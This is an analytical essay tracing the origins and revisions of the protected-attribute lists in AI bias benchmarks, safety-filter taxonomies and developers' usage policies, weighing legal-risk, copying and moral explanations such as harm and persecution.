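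Researchers use a separate set of lists to test models for bias. One of the most widely used tests is BBQ, short for Bias Benchmark for QA. It has 58,492 multiple-choice items about pairs of people. In one example, a girl and a boy stay behind after a maths lesson, and the model has to say who is bad at maths. In half the items the text does not reveal the answer, so the correct response is some version of "unknown".

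Parrish, Chen and colleagues (2021) say the nine categories in *BBQ* are "mostly taken" from those of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, and so from federal law. They widened physical appearance to include features such as weight, and they included socio-economic status, which is not a federal employment ground. They wrote every question template around a specific stereotype, using a source such as a research article, news report, Wikipedia page or personal blog as evidence that it was negative or harmful.

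That method cannot reveal harms outside the chosen categories. Parrish and colleagues designed BBQ for English-speaking contexts in the United States, and it has no caste category. A developer that relied on BBQ would not detect caste bias, however strong it was. ImplicitBBQ added caste and found that it produced some of the highest scores.

Other researchers who reused the test were also less careful to qualify where its categories came from. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), which combined BBQ with many other tests into one general evaluation, describes each template as concerning a protected category "as defined by" the EEOC, then lists socio-economic status among the groups. A reader could easily conclude that federal law protects poor applicants from discrimination, which Parrish and colleagues had not claimed.

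Yet BBQ does not seem to have shaped the rules for customers. It includes age, physical appearance and socio-economic status, but Anthropic's discrimination clause lists none of them. Developers may test models on one set of attributes and write contracts that cover another without comparing the two.

Shared hazard taxonomies, which list types of unsafe content for training and testing filters, spread categories more directly. Meta built the second version of Llama Guard in 2024 around a taxonomy from the industry consortium MLCommons. A developer that adopts such a taxonomy gets ready-made definitions of hate, violence and self-harm, and does not have to examine each entry.

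### The origin of "Age (40+)"

The documentation of LangWatch, a company that makes monitoring tools for AI applications, includes a filter prompt for Llama Guard with a much more detailed list. The prompt's section on harassment contains phrases that make little sense outside a workplace.

| Phrase in the prompt | American law it echoes |
|---|---|
| "Age (40+)" | Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967 |
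| "including being regarded as disabled" | Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 |
| "pregnancy, childbirth or related medical conditions" | Pregnancy Discrimination Act of 1978 |
| "Genetic information" | Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 |
| "Military or veteran status" | Federal laws of 1974 and 1994 on veterans' and reservists' employment |
| "Citizenship status" | Immigration Reform and Control Act of 1986 |
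| "Political activity, or affiliation" | California's Labor Code; no general federal law |

The phrase about disability is especially close to the statute. The Office of Congressional Workplace Rights' *Mental Health Accommodations in the Workplace* (2023) quotes the statutory definition, which covers people who have a substantially limiting impairment, have a record of one, or are "regarded as having such an impairment". The last group matters in employment because managers may fire healthy workers they wrongly believe are ill.

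The earliest known version of this text comes from the chip company NVIDIA, whose researchers retrained Meta's Llama Guard on their own categories. Neither LangWatch nor Meta wrote it, and the original Llama Guard taxonomy does not mention people over 40, veterans or genetic information. *AEGIS* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2024) contains nearly the same prompt as LangWatch's, and a shared mistake confirms the connection. The paper's guidelines for human annotators define harassment as "singling out an individual for marginalization". Its prompt for the model has "or" instead of "for", which makes the phrase ungrammatical, and LangWatch's prompt has the same error.

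NVIDIA's researchers probably took the list from a personnel document. They say they separated harassment from hate to match "our organizational values for the protected characteristics". NVIDIA's staff policy, *Policy Prohibiting Discrimination, Harassment & Retaliation* (2016), has two of the list's rarest entries in almost identical words: "Political activity or affiliation" and "Taking or requesting statutorily protected leave". The annotators' guidelines also forbid threats of retaliation "based on the response to the request" but never mention a request, whereas in the staff policy the request is for a sexual favour.

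The staff policy cannot be the only source, because it contains neither "40+" nor "regarded as disabled". Both ideas are common in American personnel documents and also appear on the UMass Lowell page on employment categories. The researchers may have used training material or a different version of the policy. NVIDIA's *Anti Harassment Discrimination Policy*, apparently a later version, no longer lists political activity, so the text in *AEGIS* is closer to the older version. NVIDIA has not confirmed any of this.

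The age limit of 40 has a purpose in employment law, where Congress wanted to protect older workers, but it has none in a content filter. Annotators often cannot tell how old the target of an insult is, and calling someone too old for a job is just as unkind when the person is 38 as when they are 41. The definition also covers insults unrelated to any protected characteristic, so annotators could still label the insult to the 38-year-old as harassment. Even so, someone who had thought about abuse in chatbot conversations is unlikely to have chosen this limit.

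The same paper has two different lists for hate. NVIDIA gave its annotators the eight attributes in OpenAI's classifier, in the same order, with age inserted after race. The list in the model's prompt has Meta's eight attributes plus ethnicity and caste, and ends with the awkward phrase "or disability or caste". It omits age, so the model's definition of hate left out hatred of old people, which the annotators had been asked to label as hate.

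Ghosh and colleagues began with the categories that other companies' taxonomies had in common, because the overlap "simplifies evaluation". This is sensible, since a test designed for one filter will penalise another just for defining hate differently. Every later developer therefore has a reason to keep existing terms, whether or not it worries about lawsuits or has a view on who deserves protection.

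A copied definition can also affect what models learn. NVIDIA's 12 annotators, all living in the United States, labeled 2,016 examples as hate and 1,241 as harassment, and the company trained filters on part of the dataset. The public description of one of these filters, *Aegis AI Content Safety LlamaGuard Defensive 1.0*, lists "None of the Above" for the participation of adversely affected groups in its design and testing. In August 2026, *Jagged Judges*, a study of AI models that grade other models' answers, still used a definition from the next version of NVIDIA's guidelines. That definition contains OpenAI's eight attributes plus age, in NVIDIA's order.

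### Did Anthropic copy OpenAI?

OpenAI must have named caste by April 2024, because NVIDIA's paper cites OpenAI's classifier as an influence and reproduces its definition of hate. When Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama collected Anthropic's policy that January, it did not name caste. It covered race, ethnicity, religion, nationality, gender, sexual orientation "or any other identifying trait".

Those six attributes are also the first six on OpenAI's list. Four of them are in the same position relative to each other and to sexual orientation, and only gender has moved, from second place to fifth. If both companies had ordered six attributes at random, the chance of a match this close would be

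(25 + 1) / 720 ≈ 3.6 per cent

because there are 720 possible orders, one of them identical and 25 others that differ by moving a single attribute. But people don't order such lists at random. If every drafter puts race first and sexual orientation last, only 24 orders remain, and ten of them are at least as close. The chance rises to 42 per cent, so the order is weak evidence of copying.

Anthropic's later additions are more informative. It added caste and disability, the only two attributes that OpenAI had and it did not. Disability was an obvious gap, so suppose that an independent drafter was certain to add it and then chose one more attribute at random from nine candidates, including age, gender identity, language and caste. The probability of choosing caste would be 11 per cent. If a drafter copying OpenAI had a 90 per cent chance of adding both, the additions would multiply the odds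 of copying by about eight.

That figure depends on how unusual it was to list caste. Facebook and YouTube already named it, so a drafter who knew their rules might have had an even chance of adding it without looking at OpenAI's. The shared mention of caste would then less than double the odds of copying.

Anthropic also changed OpenAI's "nationality" to "national origin", the term in Title VII. A drafter who was only copying OpenAI would have had no reason to do this. A lawyer may have checked the wording, or Anthropic may have used a third list. Facebook's rules are a possible common source for both companies, because they use "national origin" and by then also included caste. But they also list gender identity, so OpenAI and Anthropic would each have had to drop it, perhaps because both thought "gender" was enough.

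The two lists could still have been drawn up independently, since almost any American drafter would consider seven of the eight attributes. Internal drafts would be the best evidence for deciding between these explanations. A comment linking to OpenAI's documentation would point to direct borrowing, while a memo comparing caste with age, in terms of harm or litigation, would show that someone had reasoned about the choice. Archived versions of other companies' rules could reveal a common source if one of them had the same eight attributes shortly before the revision. Without such records, the two lists are more likely than not connected, but the connection could easily be through social media.

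### Copied law and legal risk

Even if developers copied their lists, the legal explanation could still be partly right if the lists they copied came from American law. Among the research documents, BBQ's list draws directly on American law, and NVIDIA's very probably traces back to it. The link is looser for social media. Facebook named sexual orientation and gender identity three years before the Supreme Court interpreted Title VII to cover them, although California law and the federal hate-crimes act already covered both.

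A list can follow the law closely even when its author faces almost no legal risk from it. NVIDIA's harassment definition names all eight grounds in the federal employment statutes, counting colour separately from race, and adds political affiliation. Anthropic's clause omits colour, age and genetic information. NVIDIA's closer match doesn't show that it worried more about discrimination suits, because the employment statutes don't govern which insults a filter catches, and a rejected job applicant could not sue because an annotator had mislabelled a sentence. NVIDIA's list matches the statutes because of the source it was drawn from, so Anthropic's weaker match is poor evidence that its lawyers calculated the legal risk of each attribute.

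Copying from federal law, even indirectly, cannot explain the inclusion of caste, because no federal statute names it. Someone must have added caste for another reason, and later drafters must have kept it. American law is a plausible indirect source for race, sex, religion, national origin and disability, but so are the moral and political movements that produced those laws. A company managing its own legal risk would have reason to revise its list when that risk changed, whereas a copied list can stay the same until somebody notices that it is out of date.

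## Do the lists change when legal or political risk changes?

Anthropic has changed the attributes on its list twice since 2023, and neither change closely followed a shift in American legal risk. The company reacted much faster to a new European law, copying two sets of attributes from it almost word for word, but into other clauses of its usage policy. OpenAI's classifier listed the same eight attributes in June 2026 as in April 2024, although in between the United States had changed presidents and a federal judge had let a major case on hiring software proceed.

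Revisions to a list can show whether a developer is responding to legal and political risk or to a group's history of persecution, which a single version cannot, because the risk changes while the history stays the same. A developer that follows risk can be expected to revise its list soon after the risk changes and to use different lists where the law differs.

### Four versions of Anthropic's rule

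Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023), which took effect on 15 September 2023, contains an early version of the rule. The company replaced the policy on 6 June 2024 and again on 15 September 2025. The table's 2025 wording comes from ConductAtlas' *Prohibition on Incitement of Violence and Hateful Behavior*, which reproduces the clause as it stood on 6 March 2026, so that change was probably made in the September 2025 revision.

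| In force from | Attributes named | Open-ended wording | What customers must not do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 September 2023 | Race, ethnicity, religion, nationality, gender, sexual orientation | "or any other identifying trait" | Encourage hate speech or harmful discriminatory practices |
| 6 June 2024 | The same six | The same | Promote discriminatory practices |
| 15 September 2025 (probably) | The same, but with national origin instead of nationality | The same | Promote discriminatory practices |
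| 12 November 2026 | The 2025 list plus caste and disability | "including", before the list | Engage in or promote discriminatory practices |

The dates show only roughly when Anthropic changed a given sentence. Its archive holds two texts dated 6 June 2024, and only one includes the paragraph that lets the company agree on different restrictions with government customers. Both contain the same attribute list.

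In 2024 Anthropic kept the list but changed the rule that contains it. The 2023 rule covered both hate speech and discrimination, and it applied to practices "that could cause harm". The 2024 version dropped the condition about harm and moved hateful behaviour into a separate clause with no list. Since then the list has applied only to discrimination "on the basis of" a listed attribute, wording common in both American and international discrimination law.

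The change from "promote" to "engage in or promote" in 2026 matters more to customers. An employer that quietly uses Claude to screen out Muslim applicants is discriminating but not promoting discrimination, so the older clause arguably did not cover it, and Anthropic would have had to rely on its general ban on illegal activity. The new verb extends the clause to decisions about jobs, housing and credit, where a software supplier is most likely to face a claim. This part of the revision best fits the legal explanation, but it would have had the same effect with any list of attributes.

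The 2026 revision made the list longer but probably made the rule narrower. Caste and disability are identifying traits, so the old ending already covered them. Without that ending, a trait has to count as a "protected attribute" to be covered, which is easy to argue for age but much harder for height, accent or parenthood. A company might make this change to limit what it has promised, to respond to free-speech critics of open-ended clauses, or simply to tidy the sentence.

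### From nationality to national origin

In *Espinoza v. Farah Manufacturing Co.* (1973), the Supreme Court held that "national origin" in Title VII refers to the country where a person was born or from which their ancestors came, not to citizenship. A clothing company in San Antonio had refused to hire Cecilia Espinoza, a lawful resident with Mexican citizenship, because it employed only US citizens. More than 96 per cent of its workers there were of Mexican ancestry, so it was willing to employ people of Espinoza's origin. The Court added that a citizenship rule could still be unlawful if its purpose or effect was to discriminate by national origin.

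A ban on discrimination by nationality could therefore forbid customers to do things that Title VII allows and other federal rules sometimes require. Many defence jobs are open only to citizens, and Anthropic won a contract with the US Defense Department in July 2025. The new term removed a possible conflict with such customers. But until November 2026 the clause still covered "any other identifying trait", which could easily include citizenship, so replacing one word had little practical effect at first.

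Another change in the same part of the policy also suggests that a lawyer worked on the wording. In June 2024 Anthropic forbade customers to "depict support" for extremist organisations. In the text that ConductAtlas captured in March 2026, the phrase is "provide material support", which is the name of a US federal crime. Two neighbouring rules therefore gained American legal terms between consecutive known versions. But Meta uses both terms in its rules for Facebook, so Anthropic could have taken them from there rather than from a statute.

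Even if a lawyer made both edits, neither was a response to new risk. The Court had decided *Espinoza* 50 years before Anthropic wrote "nationality" in its 2023 policy, and the federal crime of material support dates from the 1990s. The edits are better evidence that someone checked the wording against American law than that anyone reassessed which attributes could lead to a lawsuit.

### Disability and caste

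Anthropic's treatment of disability is harder to reconcile with close attention to American law. The Americans with Disabilities Act had been law for 33 years when the 2023 policy took effect, but the list did not name disability until November 2026.

Anthropic's own legal exposure had increased in the meantime. Its 2023 policy banned businesses from using its products to make automated decisions about employment, housing and credit. In June 2024 the company replaced that ban with safeguards, so customers could use Claude for work such as screening CVs if they provided human review and disclosure. The earlier ban may always have allowed a human to decide with Claude's help, but the new policy explicitly allowed hiring tools. A lawyer preparing for that change would have had good reason to compare the attribute list with employment law and would have found disability and age missing, but Anthropic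 added neither.

The drafters had thought of disability. The June 2024 policy names it in a clause against exploiting people and mentions disability insurance among the high-risk uses. But they left it out of the same document's discrimination clause, and it stayed out for another 29 months.

The ruling in *Mobley v. Workday* that let disability claims against a software supplier proceed came in July 2024, a few weeks after the new policy took effect. Anthropic did eventually add disability after that ruling, but the timing is weak evidence of a reaction. Suppose that the company was certain to add disability in one of the three revisions in the table, and that chance decided which. The probability that it would do so in November 2026 is then 1/3. A company responding to *Mobley* would more probably have acted at its first opportunity, in September 2025. If that date gets 60 per cent and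 November 2026 gets 40 per cent, the observation changes the odds of a reaction to *Mobley* by a factor of

0.40 / 0.33 ≈ 1.2

which is close to no change at all. The probabilities are invented, but a defender of the legal explanation can raise the factor only by arguing that a company alarmed by the ruling would have skipped a revision before acting on it.

Anthropic added caste in the same revision. Here too, no new federal statute had increased the legal risk, but publicity had grown. Christopher's investigation of caste bias in OpenAI's models appeared in 2025, and the Center for the Study of Organized Hate published an audit in 2026 that included Claude. An addition in late 2026 therefore fits reputational risk better than the risk of American litigation. It fits concern about harm equally well, because the same publications would have given a conscientious drafter new evidence of harm.

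The public explanations for the 2026 revision do not show which of these motives was behind it. Anthropic announced the revision on 8 October, and Infobae's *Anthropic prohíbe el maltrato a Claude* (2026) reports three reasons: more capable models, new kinds of misuse over the previous year, and a need for clearer examples of how the rules apply when Claude works autonomously. Marks & Clerk's *Be Nice To Claude* (2026), a law firm's guide for businesses that build on the model, describes changes on elections, weapons, surveillance and cruelty to Claude, but none on protected attributes. Infobae also notes that several of the changes wrote down rules that Anthropic already applied. That could be true of caste and disability, so the date of the revision may not be when the company began to care about either.

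Earlier announcements were similar. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) attributes that year's revision to user feedback, product changes, "regulatory developments" and enforcement priorities. Its summary covers cybersecurity, politics, policing and high-risk uses, and does not mention national origin. The revision probably introduced that term, but Anthropic did not link the term to regulation.

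### Clauses from European law

The June 2024 revision is an example of a law influencing Anthropic's policy. The European Parliament approved the EU's AI Act in March 2024. Article 5 bans certain uses of AI, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Anthropic announced the revision on 10 May, and several of the new clauses closely resemble Article 5.

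| Ban in Article 5 of the AI Act | Corresponding clause in Anthropic's policy | In the policy by |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring race, political opinions, trade union membership, beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation from biometric data | The same traits in the same order | June 2024 |
| Exploiting vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation | The same three grounds in almost the same words | June 2024 |
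| Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort behaviour | The same three kinds of technique | June 2024 |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons | A broader ban on inferring emotions, with the same exception by November 2026 | June 2024 |
| Scoring people by their social behaviour | Scoring people by their trustworthiness or social behaviour | September 2023 |

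The biometric list probably comes from the AI Act rather than the EU's data-protection regulation, which names similar traits as sensitive. Anthropic and the Act both put trade union membership before religious and philosophical beliefs, while the regulation puts it after them. For the clause on exploitation, Anthropic must have used a later text of the Act, or something based on one, because the European Commission's first draft, from 2021, mentioned age and physical or mental disability but not a "specific social or economic situation", which negotiators added later. The clause on social scoring probably comes from the first draft, which referred to people's "trustworthiness", a word that Anthropic kept but the final Act dropped.

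Anthropic's *Updating our Usage Policy* (2024) cites "an evolving landscape of laws and regulations" but does not name the AI Act. It says the company has explicitly banned the use of biometric data to infer characteristics such as race or religious beliefs. Anthropic's *Updates to our Acceptable Use Policy* says that, in the same round of changes, the company's Irish subsidiary became responsible for the personal data of users in the European Economic Area, Britain and Switzerland. Anthropic launched Claude across Europe in May 2024, so European law had just become much more important to it.

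In this case the policy followed the law closely, and the new clauses took effect about eight months before the bans in Article 5. They included traits that a California company would be unlikely to think of unprompted, such as trade union membership, and Anthropic announced the biometric clause. The discrimination clause has none of these features. Anthropic added disability decades after the relevant American statute and never added age, and the summaries of the revisions mention neither.

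A defender of the legal explanation could reasonably reply that Anthropic follows the law wherever it directly covers the company's business. Article 5 applies to companies that supply or use AI systems, and it gave Anthropic a ready-made text backed by large fines. American employment law contains no rule addressed to the developers of language models, and the ruling in *Mobley* came only after the June 2024 policy took effect. This would explain the European clauses, but it would also mean that the discrimination clause, which contains the list in dispute, was not produced in the same way.

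### One policy for many legal systems

Anthropic names the same eight attributes in every country where it operates. If legal exposure determined the attributes, the list might also vary from country to country. European employment directives cover sex, racial or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation, and a lawyer who checked the list against them would have found age missing.

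A single policy takes less work to write and enforce than separate national ones, so using one everywhere does not show that the company ignored local law. Because the policy also bans illegal activity in general, national law can determine what a customer may do even if the list stays the same.

China provides a sharper contrast because its government has written a list for AI developers. The interim measures on generative AI, in force since 15 August 2023, require providers to prevent discrimination based on ethnicity, belief, country, region, sex, age, occupation and health, among other grounds. Region is a recognisable inclusion because people from provinces such as Henan face well-known prejudice from other Chinese people. Occupation is absent from the American and European employment laws discussed above. The Chinese list omits sexual orientation, caste and political opinion. The measures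 also require providers to uphold "core socialist values", and a duty to protect dissenting opinions would fit poorly with that requirement.

These rules list the attributes for Chinese developers to consider when they choose training data and build models. They do not necessarily affect the terms that developers offer to users abroad. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its V3 model in December 2024 under a licence that prohibited discrimination based on "legally protected characteristics or categories" but did not name any. The wording came from a licence that BigScience, an international research project, had published in 2022. DeepSeek released its next major model, R1, in January 2025 under a standard software licence with no such restriction.

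BigScience's licence also forbids the exploitation of people because of their "age, social, physical or mental characteristics", which resembles the EU's draft of 2021. European legislative language therefore reached a Chinese company's licence through a shared template. Similar wording does not by itself prove that a company was worried about the law. The evidence of such concern is stronger for Anthropic, because its changes came just as it was entering the European market and matched several parts of the law at once.

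### Political pressure on social media companies

A new government can threaten a company's reputation or contracts without changing any anti-discrimination law, so changes in political risk provide a separate test. Meta and YouTube both revised their rules on hatred around the time Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025.

Meta announced its revision on 7 January, 13 days before the inauguration. It renamed its hate-speech policy "Hateful Conduct" and removed several restrictions on what users could say about immigrants, women and gay and transgender people. For example, users could now allege that people were mentally ill because of their gender or sexual orientation. Joel Kaplan, the company's head of global affairs, said users should be able to say on its platforms what people say on television or in Congress. Mark Zuckerberg called the old restrictions out of touch with mainstream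 discourse. Critics saw the changes as an attempt to please the incoming president.

Yet Meta did not change its list of protected characteristics in January 2025. The list still included gender identity, sexual orientation, caste and serious disease. Meta instead changed what the rule prohibited and made exceptions for particular groups, which mattered far more to transgender users than whether the list named them. A study that compared only the lists from before and after that month would have missed these changes.

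In April 2025 User Mag, a newsletter by the journalist Taylor Lorenz, reported that YouTube had removed "gender identity and expression" from the groups named on its hate-speech page some time between late January and early February. YouTube said that it had only edited the text and that its policy had not changed. That is possible, since the page still named sex, gender and sexual orientation. But a company that wanted to lower its political profile without changing enforcement would make the same edit and describe it the same way.

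OpenAI and Anthropic could not have removed gender identity from their general lists, as YouTube did, because neither list named it before 2025. The companies may have left it out because they expected the subject to be divisive, or just to keep the lists short, and the timing doesn't favour either explanation. Cohere is more useful to watch because its January 2024 list did name gender identity. If Cohere has since removed it and explained why, that would be better evidence than anything in the other two companies' lists.

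### The order on "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025 Trump signed an executive order titled *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It tells federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Neutrality means, among other things, that the developer must not deliberately build partisan judgements into the model's answers. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideology that distorts models, and it cites the Gemini images of 2024 without naming Google. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write both principles into their contracts and to obtain documents from suppliers, including the acceptable use policy, so federal buyers now have a reason to read a developer's attribute list.

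State officials also applied pressure. Earlier in July 2025, Missouri's attorney general demanded information from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because some of their chatbots had ranked Trump last when asked to compare recent presidents' records on antisemitism.

In November 2026 Anthropic added caste and disability to its list. OpenAI's classifier kept its eight attributes. A developer that adjusted its list to political risk could instead have added political opinion, to show that it protects conservatives too, or shortened the list, to avoid looking like a supporter of diversity programmes.

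Both companies instead made separate commitments to political neutrality. In October 2025 OpenAI published a test of political bias in ChatGPT, based on about 500 questions worded from different political positions. Anthropic published its own test in November. It gave Claude and rival models pairs of requests for the same task from opposite sides, such as an essay for a policy and an essay against it, and compared how willingly and how well each model helped. These tests measure how models behave and do not restrict customers, so an employer who used Claude to reject supporters of one party would not break any neutrality commitment.

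The companies had a sensible reason to keep the two apart. The order concerns slanted answers, which a clause in a usage policy would not correct. The clause would instead have restricted lawful customers, such as a campaign group that hires only people who share its aims. On this reading, developers responded to political risk in the documents and tests where it arose. The episode is therefore evidence against the theory that every new risk adds an entry to the list, but it does not settle whether the original entries reflect older risks.

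Anthropic also relaxed its rules on political content soon after the order. Until 2025 it had banned all campaigning and lobbying. On 15 August 2025, 23 days after Trump signed the order, it announced that it would ban only deceptive or disruptive political uses and the targeting of voters. It said users had found that the old rule got in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing. Business Today reports that the 2026 revision also dropped the blanket ban on personalised targeting, so that organisations could, for instance, prepare voter information in different languages. The order may have influenced the first change, but a company would probably need more than three weeks to rewrite its policy, and Anthropic had heard complaints from users anyway. Both changes give customers more freedom to express political opinions, but neither protects anyone from discrimination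 because of those opinions.

Anthropic does know that governments mistreat people for their politics. Marks & Clerk writes that the company tightened its surveillance clause in 2026 because it had seen growing attempts to use AI in systems that monitor political dissidents. The clause now prohibits customers from tracking people without their consent, even by analysing data that has already been collected. It applies to everyone, so it protects dissidents without naming political opinion. The drafters might therefore have thought it unnecessary to add political opinion to the discrimination list, though the clause would not help a dissident who lost a job or a flat.

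Anthropic has also kept rules that brought it into conflict with the government. In February 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to lift its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026). The designation can discourage federal agencies and defence contractors from using Claude. Nine months later Anthropic's new policy extended the weapons rules to guidance software and the arming of drones. The dispute did not concern protected attributes, and the refusal may have won the company goodwill among employees and other customers. But if Anthropic will accept such a designation to keep two restrictions, it could also have accepted some commercial cost to name political opinion or age, had it thought either important enough.

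## Do harm, persecution or human-rights commitments explain the lists better?

Moral explanations account for what the lists include better than legal risk does, but they are worse at explaining what the lists leave out. Concern about harm or past persecution would lead a developer to name caste, while the risk of American lawsuits would not. But governments have also long persecuted people for their political opinions, and human-rights treaties name political opinion, yet Anthropic's discrimination clause and OpenAI's classifier omit it. In 2023 Anthropic trained Claude on a principle that named political opinion, property and birth, but it included none of them in its discrimination rules for customers.

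### What developers say about their reasons

OpenAI is unusually open about its self-interest. In the October 2025 edition of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) sets out three goals, which are to deploy useful models, to prevent serious harm, and to keep its "license to operate" by protecting itself from legal and reputational harm. It adds that these goals can conflict, so it does not claim that what protects the public always protects the company. The first edition, from May 2024, had a vaguer aim, to "reflect well on OpenAI". When OpenAI summarised the three goals in March 2026, it kept the reference to a licence to operate but dropped the explanation about legal and reputational harm.

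A new edition of the Model Spec followed on 29 October 2026. OpenAI reorganised it around five values, including minimising harm, according to the company's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, lists the others as faithfulness to human intent, honesty, human agency and care. Equality is not among the five. But thezvi found no change in the red-line principles, where OpenAI calls human rights "paramount" to its mission.

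The new edition also changes how OpenAI explains its "root" rules, which no customer can switch off. It puts less emphasis on physical harm, which thezvi notes with regret, and more on privacy and applicable law. The 2025 edition, in which the rule on hateful content was a root rule, already mentioned violations of law, so the change brings OpenAI's stated reasons only slightly closer to the legal explanation.

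The three goals could affect which attributes OpenAI protects. OpenAI says the goals should help resolve doubts about how the rules apply, though they are not instructions to the model. The "etc." at the end of the Model Spec's attribute list creates such a doubt. Someone at OpenAI deciding whether the "etc." covers homeless people could properly ask how much harm hatred of them does and whether the decision would embarrass the company. Researchers and safety, legal and communications staff all comment on drafts, so there are people to raise both questions.

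Other companies emphasise harm and fairness. Google promised in its 2018 AI Principles to avoid unjust effects on people, particularly those related to race, ethnicity, gender, nationality, income, sexual orientation, ability, and political or religious belief. In February 2025 it replaced the principles with a shorter set that refers to human rights but has no such list. Meta says in its rules for Facebook that people speak more freely when others don't attack them for who they are, and that hateful conduct can lead to offline violence. Microsoft tells its teams in its 2022 Responsible AI Standard to minimise outputs that stereotype, demean or erase demographic groups, "including marginalized groups", and leaves each team to identify the groups.

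These statements deserve limited weight. A company can sincerely want to prevent harm and still have taken its list from a lawyer or a competitor, and the people who write its statement of values may never have seen the list's first draft. They also write for an audience. Yuval Shany, a professor of international law, thinks it fair to assume Anthropic knew its latest constitution for Claude would attract public interest, according to the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*. A stated motive is more informative if it would have led the company to choose different attributes from its rivals, and most of these motives would not have.

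### Harm

The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's theory of discrimination fits the harm explanation. In *Born Free and Equal?* (2014), he defines discrimination as treating people worse because they belong, or seem to belong, to a socially salient group. A group is socially salient if being seen as a member affects a person's dealings with others in many settings. Racial groups are socially salient, unlike groups defined by eye colour, because the same person may meet racial prejudice from an employer, a landlord and a police officer. Lippert-Rasmussen argues that when discrimination is wrong, it is wrong because of the harm it does, and that harm to people who are already badly off counts for more.

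Salience explains why a drafter who cared only about harm would still want a list. If an employer turns away everyone with green eyes, each applicant probably loses only one job, because other employers are unlikely to do the same. But a Dalit may face the same prejudice from one employer after another and lose many jobs to it.

OpenAI's Model Spec has a similar structure. A user can override its default rule against gratuitous abuse of individuals by asking for a roast, but nobody can override its rule on hateful content. In one of its examples, the assistant refuses to help a user taunt a boy at school for being gay. Jokes about the same boy's weight might hurt him just as much, but the rule on hateful content does not clearly cover them.

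American hate-crime figures support most of the entries on the lists. In 2023, the FBI recorded race, ethnicity or ancestry as the motive in about half of hate crimes, religion in a little over a fifth and sexual orientation in a little under a fifth. Disability accounted for only a percent or two, but the police appear to miss many such cases. When the Bureau of Justice Statistics surveyed victims in 2011–15, disability was a motive in about one hate crime in six, roughly the same share as religion.

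Bias also seems to make a crime more damaging. Herek, Gillis and Cogan (1999) found that gay and lesbian victims of hate crimes had more symptoms of depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress than gay and lesbian victims of comparable crimes with other motives.

There is also substantial evidence that hateful words lead to violence. David Yanagizawa-Drott's *Propaganda and Conflict* (2014) compared Rwandan villages that could receive a radio station inciting hatred of Tutsis with villages where hills blocked the signal. It estimated that the broadcasts caused about a tenth of the participation in the 1994 genocide. Müller and Schwarz's *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (2021) found that when anti-refugee posts on Facebook increased, attacks on refugees in Germany rose more in towns where more people used the site. Local internet outages weakened this relationship.

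Both studies are about mass media, whereas a chatbot usually writes for one person at a time, though that person can publish the result. The German study also poses a problem for the harm explanation, because some of the best evidence that online hatred causes violence is about refugees, whom neither Anthropic nor OpenAI names. Their lists cover refugees only through nationality, national origin, ethnicity or religion.

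Homeless people are a harder case because no listed attribute covers them. The National Coalition for the Homeless, an American advocacy group, counted more than 1,600 attacks by housed people on homeless people from 1999 to 2015, and more than 400 of the victims died. The FBI recorded fewer than 200 killings as hate crimes in those years. These figures are not directly comparable, since the Coalition collected cases largely from news reports and some attackers may have had motives other than contempt. Still, Maryland added homelessness to its hate-crime law in 2009, and Florida did the same in 2010.

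The FBI's figures cannot show this kind of harm, because the bureau records only the motives that Congress told it to record. A drafter who relied on them would find plenty of evidence for the attributes already in the statute and none for homelessness or age. Official data can therefore make a list seem to be based on harm when it is based on law.

Age is the other serious failure. For *Is It Harder for Older Workers to Find Jobs?* (2019), Neumark, Burn and Button sent employers more than 40,000 fictitious applications. For administrative jobs, women of about 65 received 47 per cent fewer callbacks than women of about 30. In an earlier experiment, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) found that applicants with typically Black names received about a third fewer callbacks than those with typically white names. The experiments covered different years and jobs, so they do not show that ageism is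 worse than racism, but they give a drafter concerned about harm in hiring a strong reason to name age.

A defender of the harm explanation can reply that naming an attribute has costs as well as benefits. A developer should name it only if

abuse prevented × harm per case > legitimate uses blocked × value per use

Age and income are then poor candidates for a usage policy's list, because many customers have lawful reasons to distinguish people by them. This is a reasonable defence of Anthropic's discrimination clause, although such a clause could exempt lawful distinctions.

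The reply does not work for OpenAI's classifier. Hardly anyone has a legitimate need for text that promotes hatred of old or homeless people, so even modest harm would justify adding age and homelessness to the list. The classifier does flag such text as harassment, but OpenAI could have treated racist abuse the same way and chose to name race instead.

### Persecution

In *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008), the American legal scholar Deborah Hellman argues that discrimination is wrong when it demeans people, which means treating them as having less moral worth than others. She denies that harm is what makes it wrong. Whether an act demeans someone depends on its social meaning and on the power of the person who does it. Intentions and hurt feelings do not determine whether it is demeaning. If one head teacher seats pupils on two sides of a hall by surname, and another seats Black pupils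 on one side and white pupils on the other, the history of segregation makes only the racial seating demeaning, even if the seats are equally good.

Hellman gives special importance to traits with a history of mistreatment or current social disadvantage, which she calls HSD traits. This is close to the persecution explanation.

In *Faces of Inequality* (2020), the philosopher Sophia Moreau offers a broader theory, arguing that discrimination can wrong people by subordinating them, by restricting their freedom to shape their lives without worrying how others see a particular trait, or by denying them a basic good they need to take part in society as equals. A group is subordinate when its members have less power and receive less respect than others, and stereotypes make this seem natural. Buildings and institutions can also help keep people subordinate, for example when a courthouse has stairs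 but no ramp.

The developers' language sometimes resembles these theories. OpenAI defines hateful content to include any language that "demeans or dehumanizes", and its rule applies whether or not anyone reads the text and suffers. Microsoft's standard also refers to demeaning outputs. Neither company cites Hellman, and "demean" is an ordinary English word, but it describes an insult to people's standing rather than an injury that a crime survey could measure.

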